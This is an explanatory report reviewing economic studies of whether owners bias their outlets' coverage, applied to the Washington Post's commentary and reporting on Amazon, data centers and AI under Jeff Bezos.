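*Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2014) compares film reviews from 12 outlets owned by News Corp or Time Warner with reviews from 324 outlets with no known conflict of interest. News Corp owned the film studio 20th Century Fox as well as the New York Post and, later, The Wall Street Journal. Time Warner owned Warner Bros. as well as Time, Entertainment Weekly and CNN. DellaVigna and Hermle chose film reviews because critics publish them constantly, many include a score, and a good review can sell tickets. They collected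 540,799 reviews of films released from 1985 on.

They again used difference-in-differences, but across films rather than years. If the New York Post rates Fox films higher than other critics do, it may rate all films generously. If it is no more generous than other critics toward films from other studios, favoritism becomes more likely. But the Post's critics may also like the sort of film that Fox makes. An outlet whose critics enjoy action films will seem biased toward any studio that makes many of them.

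To deal with this, DellaVigna and Hermle looked for films that appealed to the same viewers, using millions of ratings by ordinary users of Netflix and two other services. For each pair of films, they averaged the gap between the two ratings from each person who had rated both. Suppose three viewers give a Fox film 4, 2 and 5 stars, and a Paramount film 5, 2 and 4. The gaps are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If the same viewers give another film 2, 4 and 5 stars, its average gap from the Fox film is 1.33, so the Paramount film is the better match. DellaVigna and Hermle required matched films to have at least 40 viewers in common and release dates no more than three years apart.

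For each Fox or Warner film, DellaVigna and Hermle kept the ten closest films from studios outside the parent company. The matches for the Fox comedy *Black Knight*, for example, included *Down to Earth* and *Snow Dogs*. The matched films had similar genres, age ratings and numbers of theaters, although the method did not use this information to choose them.

The News Corp outlets rated Fox films 0.2 points out of 100 lower than the comparison predicted. For Time Warner the difference was zero. The study was precise enough to detect a small bias. With 95 percent confidence, DellaVigna and Hermle ruled out a bias of more than 1.9 points at News Corp and 1.7 at Time Warner. One star on a four-star scale is worth 25 points, so the News Corp limit is equivalent to adding one star to the rating of one in every 13 Fox films.

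Without the matching, DellaVigna and Hermle would have reported a bias, because a simpler comparison with all other films showed a statistically significant lean of 2 points toward Fox in the News Corp outlets. The lean disappeared when the researchers dropped films unlike those that Fox and Warner made. News Corp's critics also gave higher scores to other studios' films that resembled Fox's, so the apparent favoritism reflected the critics' taste in films.

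DellaVigna and Hermle then looked for bias that an average score might hide. They found no more favoritism toward the company's big-budget films, where a good review should be worth more. Editors did not assign the company's films to more generous critics. Of 12 individual critics, one showed a significant bias, which could easily be chance.

They could also test for omission, because a complete list of films exists. An outlet might help its sister studio by reviewing the studio's good films and ignoring the bad ones. The News Corp outlets showed no sign of this. Time did seem to prefer reviewing the better Warner films, but it had done so before it had any connection with Warner, and it did the same with Fox films.

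Their last test concerned Rotten Tomatoes, which labels reviews "fresh" or "rotten". News Corp owned it from 2005 to 2010. Staff had to use their judgment when a critic gave no score, and few users would have known who owned the site. DellaVigna and Hermle still found no bias toward Fox.

The main limitation is that the result comes from film criticism. Unlike a short report on a company's earnings, a film review is signed by a critic whose reputation depends on their taste, and it can be checked by any reader who sees the film.

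### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what a favorable article was worth to the owner and in how easily a reader could have caught the slant.

| Study | Coverage | What the owner stood to gain | How a reader could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Hermle | American and British film reviews | An estimated $40,000 to $300,000 for an extra star | Read other reviews or see the film | No bias |
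| Bajo and colleagues | Italian company news | A better image for a shareholder's company | Compare the wording in another paper | 12 percent fewer negative words |
| Ru and colleagues | Chinese company news | A higher value for the investor's shares | Compare the wording in another paper | 14.4 percent more positive |
| Gilens and Hertzman | American news about a law | The right to own more television stations | Learn about the law elsewhere | 15 percent of stories mentioned drawbacks, against 58 percent |

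The size of the stake probably explains part of the pattern. DellaVigna and Hermle estimate that an extra star in a New York Post review would have earned News Corp about $40,000, and one in Time would have earned Time Warner about $300,000. Adding a star to the Post's reviews of all 448 Fox films since 1993 would have brought in nearly $20 million, spread over many years. A share of airwaves worth up to $70 billion was a much stronger temptation. The Italian and Chinese studies also found more slant where the stake was larger. Film reviews, however, were no more slanted for films with larger budgets, perhaps because no single film was worth the fixed cost of interfering.

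How easily readers can detect bias probably matters too. Anyone can compare a film's reviews, but few readers would notice that a story about television rules left out critics' objections. This probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because bias in the Rotten Tomatoes test would have been hard to see and still did not appear.

Reputation is a less convincing explanation. DellaVigna and Hermle credit it with keeping critics honest, but they infer this from the absence of bias and did not measure reputation. In Italy, the three reputable papers slanted less than Il Giornale but still slanted. Country alone can't explain the bias either. Newspapers have closer ties to industry in Italy and China than in the United States, yet bias also appeared in American coverage of the Telecommunications Act and in the Journal's coverage of News Corp's rivals.

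Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. DellaVigna and Hermle showed that a reasonable comparison can suggest favoritism where there is none. The Italian study and those on the 1996 law used weaker controls than DellaVigna and Hermle's matching, so their estimates may be too high. The Chinese study is harder to dismiss because it followed the same newspaper's coverage of the same company over time.

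After News Corp bought The Wall Street Journal in 2007, the paper's business news became more negative toward News Corp's competitors, but its film critic was no kinder to films from News Corp's studio, Fox. He reviewed too few Fox films under the new owner for a precise estimate. If both findings are right, the effect of an owner's interests on coverage depends on the kind of article as well as the outlet.

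### Which of these conditions apply to AI coverage

Reviews of AI products resemble film reviews. Dozens of outlets test the same chatbot or smart speaker, and readers can try it themselves, so a favorable review in one newspaper does little for Amazon. Geoffrey Fowler's harsh columns in the Post about Alexa and Prime are what one would expect from DellaVigna and Hermle's result, and they are weak evidence of how the paper would treat other subjects.

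Reports of bad news about an AI company, such as weak earnings, a lawsuit or a safety failure, are closer to the articles in the Italian and Chinese studies. Any slant is likely to take the form of milder wording rather than silence. Bezos owns all of the Post and a very valuable stake in Amazon, and both features went with more slant in those studies. But he did not need outside money to keep the paper alive, and the Chinese papers that slanted most depended on outside capital.

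Of all AI coverage, stories about laws on AI and data centers are most like those about the Telecommunications Act. The rules are technical, the owner may be lobbying over them, and readers can't easily tell which objections a story has left out. The $60 billion that Amazon was spending on new sites in four states is also close to the highest estimate of what all American broadcasters together stood to receive. If ownership affects any AI coverage, it should affect coverage of these laws, and the sign would be stories that describe a law's benefits but not its drawbacks.

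In 1996 all the big broadcast networks wanted the same thing, so none had a reason to cover the issue. Snider and Page distinguish this industry-wide bias from bias toward one company. The owners of today's outlets, by contrast, don't all want the same AI policy, and many large news organizations have no technology owner. A blackout as complete as the networks' in 1996 is therefore unlikely, unless licensing deals create a similar shared interest.

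Kedia and Kim's result is a reason to look at coverage of rivals as well. An outlet that never flatters its owner's AI company could still be unusually hard on a competitor. Harsh coverage of OpenAI is easier to predict for Musk than for Bezos, since OpenAI is both a competitor and a customer of Amazon.

Even a real effect might be too small for readers to notice. At the three reputable Italian papers, the softening came to about two negative words in every 1,000. Regular readers of the Post's Amazon coverage, and the editor who approved the stories, could miss a difference of that size for years.

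## How much does an owner change what an outlet publishes?

Much of what an outlet publishes about AI, such as a story on chatbots in schools, has nothing to do with its owner's companies. The owner could still influence it by changing the subjects the outlet covers and the way it leans politically. Economists disagree about how much owners do this. In the best-known American study, readers account for far more of newspapers' political slant than owners do, but newer research on websites and broadcasters has found large shifts after some changes of owner.

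### Readers and owners of American newspapers in 2005

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) used differences in the wording of Republicans and Democrats in Congress to measure the slant of 433 daily newspapers, which together had 74 percent of American daily circulation. In 2005, for example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Both terms mean the federal tax on the assets of people who have died.

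The researchers picked 1,000 short phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. For each phrase, they calculated how its use varied with the politics of a member's constituency, measured by George W. Bush's share of the vote there in 2004. They then estimated what kind of constituency a member who talked the way a given newspaper wrote would represent.

Suppose that members from places where nobody voted for Bush never say "death tax", while for members from places where everybody did, it makes up 20 of every 1,000 phrases counted. A newspaper that used it 10 times per 1,000 would sound like a member from an evenly divided district, and would score 0.5 on that phrase. In general, if members use a phrase with frequency a + by, where y is the Bush vote, and a newspaper uses it with frequency f, the phrase puts the newspaper at (f − a)/b. The index averages these estimates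 over all the phrases, giving each a weight of b²:

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b².

The weights mean that a phrase counts for little if its use hardly changes with politics.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers' slant followed the politics of their local markets. Readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the variation in measured slant, while the owner's identity explained about 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner tended to lean the same way, with a correlation of 0.29, but largely because chains own papers in similar places. Once they adjusted for the state and the local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09. Political donations by the owners' companies and executives did not predict slant either. After three important ownership changes between 2000 and 2005, the papers' slant showed no clear shift toward that of the new owner's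 other papers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested whether newspapers were shaping their readers' politics instead of following them. They used local church attendance, which predicts how a place votes but which a newspaper is unlikely to affect, and the relationship between papers' slant and readers' politics held. They also found a financial reason for papers to follow their readers. Within the same metropolitan area, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donors gave to Republicans. They estimated that an average paper would lose about 18 percent of its profit, before fixed costs, if it moved one standard deviation (a typical distance between a paper and the average) from its most profitable slant, though this estimate is imprecise.

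### How much influence a 4 percent share allows

Gentzkow and Shapiro's index of slant is noisy. When they applied it to members of Congress, knowing how each member's constituency had voted, only 37 percent of the variation in the index reflected real differences in politics. If the index is equally noisy for newspapers, readers account for more than half of the real variation in slant and owners for about a tenth. The margin of error is wide, and the owners' share could be anywhere from zero to a third.

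The average effect can also be low when a few owners have large effects. Suppose one owner in 20 moves a newspaper's slant by a full standard deviation and the other 19 have no effect. Owners would then account for 0.05 × 0.95 × 1², or just under 5 percent of the variation, which is close to what Gentzkow and Shapiro found. They also estimate that moving a paper one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would reduce its profit by about 18 percent. Few chains would accept that loss, but Jeff Bezos could easily afford it.

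Gentzkow and Shapiro's method is also poorly suited to an owner like Bezos, because it detects an owner's influence from similarities among the owner's papers. If someone owns only one newspaper, the method can't separate that person's influence from the paper's other peculiarities. The 4 percent figure therefore mostly describes chains. The ownership analysis also excludes four papers with national readerships, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, because they had no clear home market.

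Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their index covers many subjects at once, and that an owner may still influence coverage of a subject in which he has a strong interest. They cite Gilens and Hertzman's study of the 1996 Telecommunications Act as an example. Someone can therefore accept their result and still expect the Washington Post to cover Amazon leniently.

### Websites that share an owner

*Who Owns the Online Media?* (Matter and Widmer, 2026), a much larger recent study, found that outlets with the same owner publish similar news. Matter and Widmer looked for the owners of 4,578 news websites that regularly cover politics in the United States, Canada and eight European countries. The share of sites with identified owners ranged from almost 40 percent in the United States to 90 percent in Germany, and was lower among smaller sites. They distinguished a site's ultimate owners from its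 immediate owner, the company that registered its web address. For 2,019 of the sites, they had enough data to compare coverage in two periods, 2019 to mid-2020 and 2022 to mid-2023.

They measured the similarity of two sites' coverage by doubling the number of events that both reported and dividing by the total number that each reported. If one site covers events A, B and C, and another covers A and D, they have one event in common, and their similarity is

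2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4.

If two sites each cover 100 events, the score is the share of those events they have in common. Pairs with the same immediate owner averaged 0.42, or 42 shared events out of 100. Pairs with different owners averaged 0.04. Being in the same country made little difference, since pairs from one country with different owners averaged only about 0.06.

Companies may buy outlets that already resemble each other, so Matter and Widmer also followed the same pairs of sites as their ownership changed. A pair's similarity was 0.33 higher when the two sites had the same immediate owner. Sites that later came under one owner had been growing slightly less alike beforehand.

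This estimate depends heavily on a few large groups of sites. The restructuring of one portfolio of 102 American local news sites accounts for 43 percent of the pairs whose ownership changed. Matter and Widmer recalculated the estimate without that restructuring, and again with every ownership change counting equally, however many pairs it involved.

| Calculation | Increase in coverage similarity under the same owner | Increase in tone similarity under the same owner |
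|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Without the largest restructuring | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Every ownership change counts equally | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The last row is the best guide to what happens when one person buys one or two outlets. It implies about 6 more shared events per 100, not 33. Also, four-fifths of the pairs that changed went from the same owner to different owners. The study therefore mostly shows that outlets cover fewer of the same events when they stop sharing an owner, and it provides less evidence about what a new owner does after a purchase.

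### Shared copy and the owner's politics

Owners can make their outlets' coverage similar by saving money. If a company pays one reporter to cover a storm and runs the article on 50 websites, the sites' coverage will look alike even if the owner has no opinion about what they publish.

Matter and Widmer compared political events with other events to separate the effect of shared copy from that of political influence. Shared copy should make coverage more similar on every subject, while an owner's political line should matter mainly for politics. Sharing an owner raised the similarity of coverage by 0.33 for political events and 0.26 for others, so shared copy probably explains much of the overlap. It raised the similarity of tone by 0.27 for political events and 0.13 for others. They interpret that gap in tone as a sign that owners also influence how their outlets report politics.

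The evidence for political influence is weaker than a doubling suggests. The tone score also falls when two sites cover different events, so it partly repeats the finding about coverage. Among events that both sites covered, the gap between political and other events shrank to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

Matter and Widmer got a more precise answer by comparing different sites' reports on the same event. Software scored how positive or negative each article's language was, not whether it leaned left or right. When the owner's other sites were one point more positive about a political event, a site's own report was 0.156 points more positive. For other events, the figure was 0.131, so the association was about a fifth stronger for politics. Matter and Widmer acknowledge that this difference might arise simply because sites with the same owner share more political copy than other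 copy.

Matter and Widmer found nearly the same effect when they looked only at American sites, so the European outlets don't explain the difference from Gentzkow and Shapiro's result. They suggest that reusing an article across a company's outlets is much cheaper online than it was in print. They also point out that the two studies measured different things, and they see their findings as adding to the earlier result without overturning it.

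This explanation is convincing. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured whether a newspaper's language leaned left or right, and they left out Associated Press stories where they could to focus on what each newspaper wrote itself. A company that sent one neutral report on a storm to 50 sites would greatly increase similarity by Matter and Widmer's measure without changing Gentzkow and Shapiro's index. A newspaper's political lean could therefore depend largely on its readers, while its owner decided how much of its news came from a shared newsroom.

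### Three buyers of local television stations

If owners changed outlets only to save money, similar companies should change the outlets they buy in similar ways. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) tested this with the three largest owners of American local television stations, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, which each own roughly 100 stations affiliated with the big networks. Using transcripts of local newscasts from 723 stations between 2013 and 2019, the study compared each purchased station, before and after its sale, with other stations in the same market.

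The three companies had different effects. After Sinclair bought a station, each newscast mentioned about 1.5 fewer local places, compared with an average of 15. After Nexstar bought one, mentions rose by between 1 and 1.4. Gray's purchases made no significant difference. Mentions of local politicians also fell under Sinclair and rose under Nexstar, in both cases by roughly 30 to 40 percent of the average. Martin and his colleagues conclude that who the owner is matters more than how large the company is.

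Sinclair can save money by producing a segment on national politics once and broadcasting it everywhere, but so could Nexstar. Martin and colleagues suspect that politics explains the difference. A family with openly conservative views controls Sinclair, and the company's executives give mostly to Republicans. Nexstar has no controlling shareholder, and its political action committee splits its donations evenly between the parties. Earlier research they cite found that stations Sinclair bought covered more national politics and framed it more conservatively. This evidence is suggestive, but comparing three companies can't establish which of their many differences matters.

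Viewers hardly reacted when Sinclair's stations cut local news and ran about 6 percent more advertising during newscasts. Martin and his colleagues could rule out an audience loss of more than about 3 percent. The anchors, time slots and look of the programs generally stayed the same, so many viewers may not have known that the station had a new owner. This weakens the argument that audiences hold owners back. Gentzkow and Shapiro inferred their 18 percent penalty from where newspapers sold well, without observing readers leave after a paper changed its slant. Martin and his colleagues tracked the audience after a change, but they measured its reaction to less local news and more advertising, not to a new political slant.

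Competition may still have limited the harm to the public. Martin and his colleagues found no clear effect of the purchases on what residents knew about their representatives in Congress. They think this is because most markets have three or four stations that produce news, and a purchase usually changes only one of them.

### Soon-Shiong's newspapers and Bolloré's channels

Station groups are large companies whose main business is broadcasting, so they are an imperfect guide to how a billionaire who made his money elsewhere will act as an owner. Patrick Soon-Shiong is a much closer comparison. *Local News, Billionaire Owners, and Political Accountability* (Archer and Torres, 2024) examines what happened to the Los Angeles Times and The San Diego Union-Tribune after he bought them in June 2018.

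Archer and Torres used software that estimates the probability that an article is investigative. Its developers had trained it on 562 investigative articles, including prize winners. For each newspaper, Archer and Torres added up the probabilities for all the articles in a week, then used difference-in-differences to compare Soon-Shiong's papers with seven others, including the San Francisco Chronicle and the Houston Chronicle. By 2019 the weekly total at his papers had risen by about 1.4 relative to the others, or roughly one or two more investigative articles a week at each paper.

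Soon-Shiong's money is a likely reason for this result. He increased the number of journalists at the Los Angeles Times from about 400 to 540, although part of that increase may have come after the study ended. The result also fits Martin Baron's account of the Post's growth in Bezos's early years as owner. But only two of the nine papers in the comparison belonged to Soon-Shiong, so something else that happened at those two around 2018 could have produced the result.

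Soon-Shiong changed the topics his papers covered less than the amount of investigative reporting they did. The share of local news in their main sections stayed the same for at least 18 months after the purchase. In print, the papers ran somewhat more about policing and community events, and less national news. The changes were larger on Twitter, where the papers promoted serious local news and stories about the entertainment industry more often, and sport and sensational crime less often. Archer and Torres did not measure political slant or coverage of Soon-Shiong's companies, and their data end in 2019.

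They warn that other billionaires may not behave as he did in those early years. After the casino owner Sheldon Adelson bought the Las Vegas Review-Journal, its journalists reportedly struggled to keep him from influencing editorial decisions.

The billionaire Vincent Bolloré changed the politics of a French news channel within a few years of taking over its parent, the Canal+ television group, in 2015. In 2013 and 2014, the channel, now called CNews, had given guests from the radical right 7.4 percent of its airtime. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022) found that this share had risen by nearly 15 percentage points by 2019 and 2020. The study used difference-in-differences, so a general rise of the French right is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Part of the change came through staff turnover, since hosts were more likely to leave the channels that had been further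 to the left.

*Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same research, found that the outlet's decisions, not its journalists' personal preferences, accounted for three-quarters of the differences in political coverage. Many journalists left after Bolloré's takeover, and most of those who stayed adapted to the new line. Salary records show that he had to pay them almost nothing extra to do so. The paper attributes this to journalists' weak bargaining position in an industry in crisis.

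### What applies to an owner with a technology business

Bolloré's takeover shows that a determined owner can change a national outlet's general line, even if most owners of American newspapers in 2005 did not. Bezos and the Ellisons have the same power to choose editors, and journalists in the United States may be in no better position to resist. After the Post's layoffs, for example, a reporter who disliked a new editor's direction would have had to compete with many former colleagues for jobs elsewhere. This weakens the argument that professional norms restrain owners.

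Savings from shared copy matter much less for Bezos, who owns one newspaper, and Marc Benioff, who owns one magazine. They matter more for the Ellisons, who could combine some of the reporting at CBS News and CNN. Matter and Widmer compared pairs of sites that had different immediate owners but shared some ultimate owners. A pair's coverage was 0.19 more similar when the overlap in ultimate ownership exceeded half. If CBS News and CNN start running the same stories about AI, a wish to save money would be at least as plausible an explanation as a wish to help Oracle. A change in how the two networks cover Oracle and its rivals, but not other companies, would be one sign of a wish to help Oracle.

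The muted reaction of Sinclair's viewers suggests that an owner might lose hardly any of an outlet's audience by quietly not replacing AI reporters who leave. Bezos, by contrast, lost many subscribers after he blocked the Washington Post's presidential endorsement.

None of these studies measured how outlets cover AI, and a political index could miss a change in that coverage. Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrases come from 2005 debates on subjects such as inheritance taxes, stem cells and the war in Iraq. A newspaper could go from opposing every new data center to welcoming them all without changing its score on their index. Their finding that owners explain little of a newspaper's political slant is therefore weak evidence about whether a technology owner influences its coverage of AI. Bolloré's success in moving CNews to the right is also weak evidence, because an owner with an AI company to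 protect may not care about politics.

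## The Washington Post on Amazon, data centers and AI

The Washington Post is the best-documented case of a technology executive's newspaper covering his own industry. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, openly took charge of the opinion section in 2025, but nobody has produced evidence that he gave the newsroom orders about Amazon. Since he took charge, the opinion section has campaigned for data centers, while the paper's reporters have written at length about the objections to them.

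### The new opinion section

According to Nieman Lab's *Jeff Bezos declares opinions questioning “free markets” no longer welcome* (2025), newspaper owners could traditionally use the editorial page to support any candidate they liked. Bezos's instruction of February 2025 also restricted columnists and outside contributors. He wrote that viewpoints opposed to personal liberties and free markets would "be left to be published by others". Ruth Marcus objected in her resignation letter that readers would stop trusting columnists to write what they believed, "not what the owner has deemed acceptable".

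Bezos wanted enthusiasm as well as compliance. David Shipley, the opinion editor, had carried out the order to block the Harris endorsement. According to *One Year Later*, a hostile review of the section by the left-wing site Truthdig, Bezos told Shipley that any answer short of "hell yes" to the new direction had to be a no, and Shipley resigned. His successor, Adam O'Neal, a former Wall Street Journal editorial writer, told the staff that "simply being reconciled to these changes is not enough". Truthdig names 11 writers who left in quick succession.

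After a turnover like that, Bezos would not need to give orders about data centers. Most of the remaining writers probably believe what they publish, and O'Neal could truthfully say that nobody had told him what to write about Amazon. Bezos influenced the opinion side by choosing the people, so testimony like Geoffrey Fowler's about the news side would reveal little about the opinion side.

### Three editorials in October 2025

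In less than two weeks in October 2025, the Post published three editorials that favored Bezos's business interests without mentioning them. Folkenflik, who covers the media for NPR, identified the interest that each editorial left out.

| Editorial | Position | Interest the Post did not mention |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, small nuclear reactors | Called the military's plan to develop them "a worthy gamble" | Amazon had bought a stake in X-energy, which develops small reactors, to power its data centers; Bezos's private investment fund had a stake in a Canadian nuclear fusion venture |
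| October 18, self-driving cars | Urged officials in Washington, D.C., to approve them faster | Amazon's self-driving car company, Zoox, had announced less than three weeks earlier that Washington would be its next market |
| October 25, the White House ballroom | Defended President Trump's demolition of the East Wing to make room for it | Amazon was helping to pay for the ballroom |

The Post's ballroom editorial first ran without mentioning Amazon's donation. The paper added the mention a day later, after Bill Grueskin of Columbia pointed out the omission and contacted the paper, but it did not tell readers that it had changed the text.

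The self-driving editorial has the closest connection to Amazon's profits, because Zoox could not carry paying passengers in Washington until officials allowed it. The reactor editorial is less closely connected, because a military program would help X-energy only indirectly. In the ballroom case, Amazon had no product to sell, and the likely benefit was Trump's goodwill.

Amazon has investments in so many industries that a busy editorial page will often touch on one of them by accident. Folkenflik also picked these three editorials because they lacked a disclosure, and did not calculate how often the Post's editorials included one. However, Marcus told him that when she was deputy editor of the page, "we never knowingly failed to disclose" such conflicts. Three lapses in two weeks suggest that the page had become less consistent about disclosure, though Marcus could not tell whether the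 cause was "negligence or worse".

### What the editorial board wrote about AI

The Post's editorial board has repeatedly attacked Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to stop construction of AI data centers. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), the bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI safety and prosperity.

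The board had called the moratorium Sanders's "worst idea yet" earlier in the year. Common Dreams reports that the editorial condemned "AI doomerism" and accused politicians of "fearmongering" about water use and environmental damage. After the March announcement, the board put Sanders on "the lunatic fringe" and called him "the leading Luddite of the 2020s". Two weeks later, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center. The board wrote that opposition to AI could turn into "an irrational frenzy" and recalled earlier violence by "deranged Luddites".

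A later editorial came closest to discussing AI risk. Sanders had invited two Chinese academics to the Capitol, where, according to the board, they urged Americans to develop AI more slowly. The board replied, "Of course that's what Beijing wants Washington to do." That reply is about who benefits from a slowdown, not whether fast development is dangerous. The Chinese government could want the United States to slow down even if the danger were real.

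These quotations come from the Post's critics, who picked the harshest lines. Robinson (2026), in *The Bezos Post Editorial Page Has Become a Mouthpiece for Pro-Billionaire Propaganda*, complains that the board's attacks on Sanders ignored worries about energy use, which drive much of the opposition. Common Dreams likewise found that the "worst idea yet" editorial did not mention towns that feared higher electricity bills. Newspapers with television stations similarly favored the 1996 Telecommunications Act by leaving out its main drawback. But they did so in news stories, and readers expect an editorial to argue one side.

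The board's views on AI are close to those Bezos expresses in public. Bezos told The Wall Street Journal that AI would create more than ten times as many jobs as it eliminated, and the opinion section ran a piece headlined "Why the AI jobs panic is misplaced". In June 2026, Bezos told CNBC that AI and data centers were like a knife, which people can use well or badly, and that governments should regulate particular uses instead of banning the technology (TechNews' *貝佐斯肯定政府監管 AI 有必要合理性，但不是從此不蓋資料中心這麼簡單* (2026)). He also said that regulation had a reasonable role, and gave the federal agencies that oversee aviation and medicines as examples.

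### Farhi's review and the Post's reply

In June 2026, Washingtonian published Paul Farhi's review of six months of the Post's commentary on data centers. Farhi found no editorial or opinion column that opposed building them, though the paper did print letters to the editor debating the construction boom.

Some pieces said near the end that Bezos owned the Post, but many did not. A June 8 editorial that criticized politicians for opposing new projects did not mention him. In May, a retired Air Force officer argued in a guest column that data centers were "foundational" to American military power. An editor's note gave the officer's credentials but did not mention the paper's owner. A guest column in March claimed that blocking data centers would leave the benefits of AI to the wealthiest, but did not note that one of the world's richest people owned the paper. A 50-minute podcast called "Why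 data centers don't deserve so much hate" did not mention Bezos's interest either.

Farhi did not count how many pieces carried a disclosure, so it is hard to say how often the Post omitted one. Truthdig goes too far in saying that the editorials fail to disclose Bezos's ties to AI, because the "worst idea yet" editorial included a disclosure. The evidence fits careless editing better than a policy of concealment.

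O'Neal and his deputy, James Hohmann, did not respond to Farhi. A Post spokesperson, Olivia Petersen, declined to discuss particular articles. She said the Post tries to tell readers who owns the paper when an editorial discusses Amazon or its founder "in a meaningful way", and that its "about" page also names the owner.

Under Petersen's standard, an editorial that argued for data centers everywhere would need no disclosure if it didn't name a company, even though Amazon is one of the largest builders. The editorials on reactors and self-driving cars would also need no disclosure if they never mentioned Amazon. A better rule would require disclosure whenever the owner gains from the policy, though editors would then have to keep track of everything Bezos owns.

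Editorial writers can mention a conflict of interest in a few words, though it is easier to point out a politician's conflict than their own employer's. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an editorial about data centers that mentioned Senator Dave McCormick's support for them. It added, in a parenthetical "conflict of interest alert," that McCormick's wife was an executive at Meta.

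### The OpenAI deal

The Post also has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which its opinion section has hardly mentioned. Under the agreement, announced on April 22, 2025, ChatGPT shows summaries and quotations from Post articles, with links to the originals. Digiday's *Media Briefing* notes that, unlike Time's deal with OpenAI the year before, the announcement did not mention training AI models on the articles. It is unclear how much the Post earns from the deal.

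Farhi found that the opinion section did not mention this deal even in columns about ChatGPT. He also found no mention of OpenAI's $138 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud business in the Post's supportive commentary. The two deals make OpenAI a customer of both the newspaper and its owner's main company.

A general indifference to disclosure would explain why the Post left out both Bezos's stake and its own contract with OpenAI. If editors had wanted only to hide their owner's stake, they would have had little reason to omit a contract that the paper itself had announced.

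### What reporters wrote about data centers

The Post's news reporting on data centers has been much more critical than its commentary. Farhi found stories about noise, air pollution, effects on neighbors, and strain on the electrical grid and water supplies. On June 7, 2026, the day before the editorial criticizing politicians who opposed new projects, the paper ran a front-page story about residents fighting an Amazon data center near Columbus, Ohio. The paper disclosed in the story that Bezos owned the Post. Farhi judged the news side "generally" rigorous and consistent about such disclosures.

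FAIR (Fairness & Accuracy In Reporting), a progressive media watchdog, describes the news side differently. Its November 2025 article, republished by Truthdig as *WaPo Goes to Bat for Data Centers*, lists several news stories in which the Post did not disclose Bezos's interest. In January 2025, for instance, the Post quoted a director of the Data Center Coalition arguing against new taxes and restrictions in Virginia, but did not say that Amazon's cloud business belonged to the group.

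FAIR also objected to an October 2025 story headlined "There's a Reason Electricity Prices Are Rising. And It's Not Data Centers." The story argued that extra demand for electricity can lower prices. This is correct if the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents for each. If a data center buys another 250 million, and serving it costs almost nothing extra, the price can fall to 8 cents. But if the data center requires new power lines and plants costing $50 million a year, the price has to rise to 12 cents. FAIR complained that the second case is the relevant one where data centers are growing quickly. A Virginia state study had concluded that their demand would probably raise costs "for all customers".

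Other examples on FAIR's list weaken its case that the Post protected Amazon, because the paper's coverage was not always gentle when it left out a disclosure. After the November 2025 elections, the Post ran an analysis with the subheading "Data centers are spiking utility rates and angering voters". FAIR criticized the analysis for naming Amazon only in the photo captions, but an editor trying to help Amazon would not have chosen that subheading.

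Accounts of the paper's disclosures may differ partly because FAIR's examples date from 2024 and 2025, while Farhi was writing in mid-2026, by which time the newsroom may have improved. But Folkenflik already described the reporters' disclosures as routine in October 2025, the month of the electricity story. None of the three published a complete list of stories, and each may have noticed different ones. Reporters probably disclosed Bezos's interest more reliably than editorial writers did, but not every time.

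Even the Post's ideological allies draw on its reporting. *Data Center Savior* (Wolfe, 2026), an August 2026 newsletter from the libertarian magazine Reason, cited the Post for the details of Trump's order speeding up federal permits. National Review's *How the Left Convinced Americans* argues that activists have exaggerated the harm from data centers, and it uses a Post poll of Virginia voters as evidence that public opinion is turning against the centers. A newsroom trying to improve the reputation of data centers would probably not have publicized that poll.

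### The layoffs and technology coverage

The February 2026 layoffs could change the news side's coverage even if Bezos never comments on a story. The dismissed journalists included Fowler and the reporter who covered Amazon. The New York Times later put the total at more than 350, according to CJR's *The Washington Post Enters Its Amazon Era* (2026), somewhat above the first reports.

Bezos said of the paper's future that "the data tells us what is valuable and where to focus". The Post's leaders never explained, in public or to Fowler, why this meant less technology coverage (Roush). Fowler responded by citing a Pew Research Center finding that only 50 percent of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, down from 71 percent in 2015. He took this as a sign that readers wanted the companies held to account. He may be right, but people can distrust an industry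 without reading articles about it. The Post has data on what its subscribers read but has not published it.

*Regime Change*, a book by the New York Times reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, gives a more personal explanation. Truthdig quotes their account of Bezos complaining to Trump that the Post's employees "don't listen", unlike those at his other companies. If the quotation is accurate, Bezos was frustrated with the newsroom's independence in general, but it does not show that he objected to its coverage of Amazon.

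One of the critical data-center stories that Farhi described appeared four months after the layoffs, so the cuts did not end such reporting. But much of it draws on protests, public hearings and utility filings, which a politics or energy reporter can cover. It is much harder to investigate how Amazon sells AI to the government, or whether one of its AI products is safe, without sources inside the company, which take years to develop. Any damage from the layoffs is therefore more likely to be in such investigations, and nobody will notice that they are missing. No published count seems to compare the Post's technology stories before and after the cuts.

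### Older counts of Amazon coverage

Two attempts to measure the Post's coverage of Amazon predate the AI boom. In 2017, Adam Johnson of FAIR reviewed 190 articles about Amazon that the Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had published over the previous year. Johnson judged that 6 percent of the articles leaned negative and that none was an investigative exposé. Salon (2017) republished the results.

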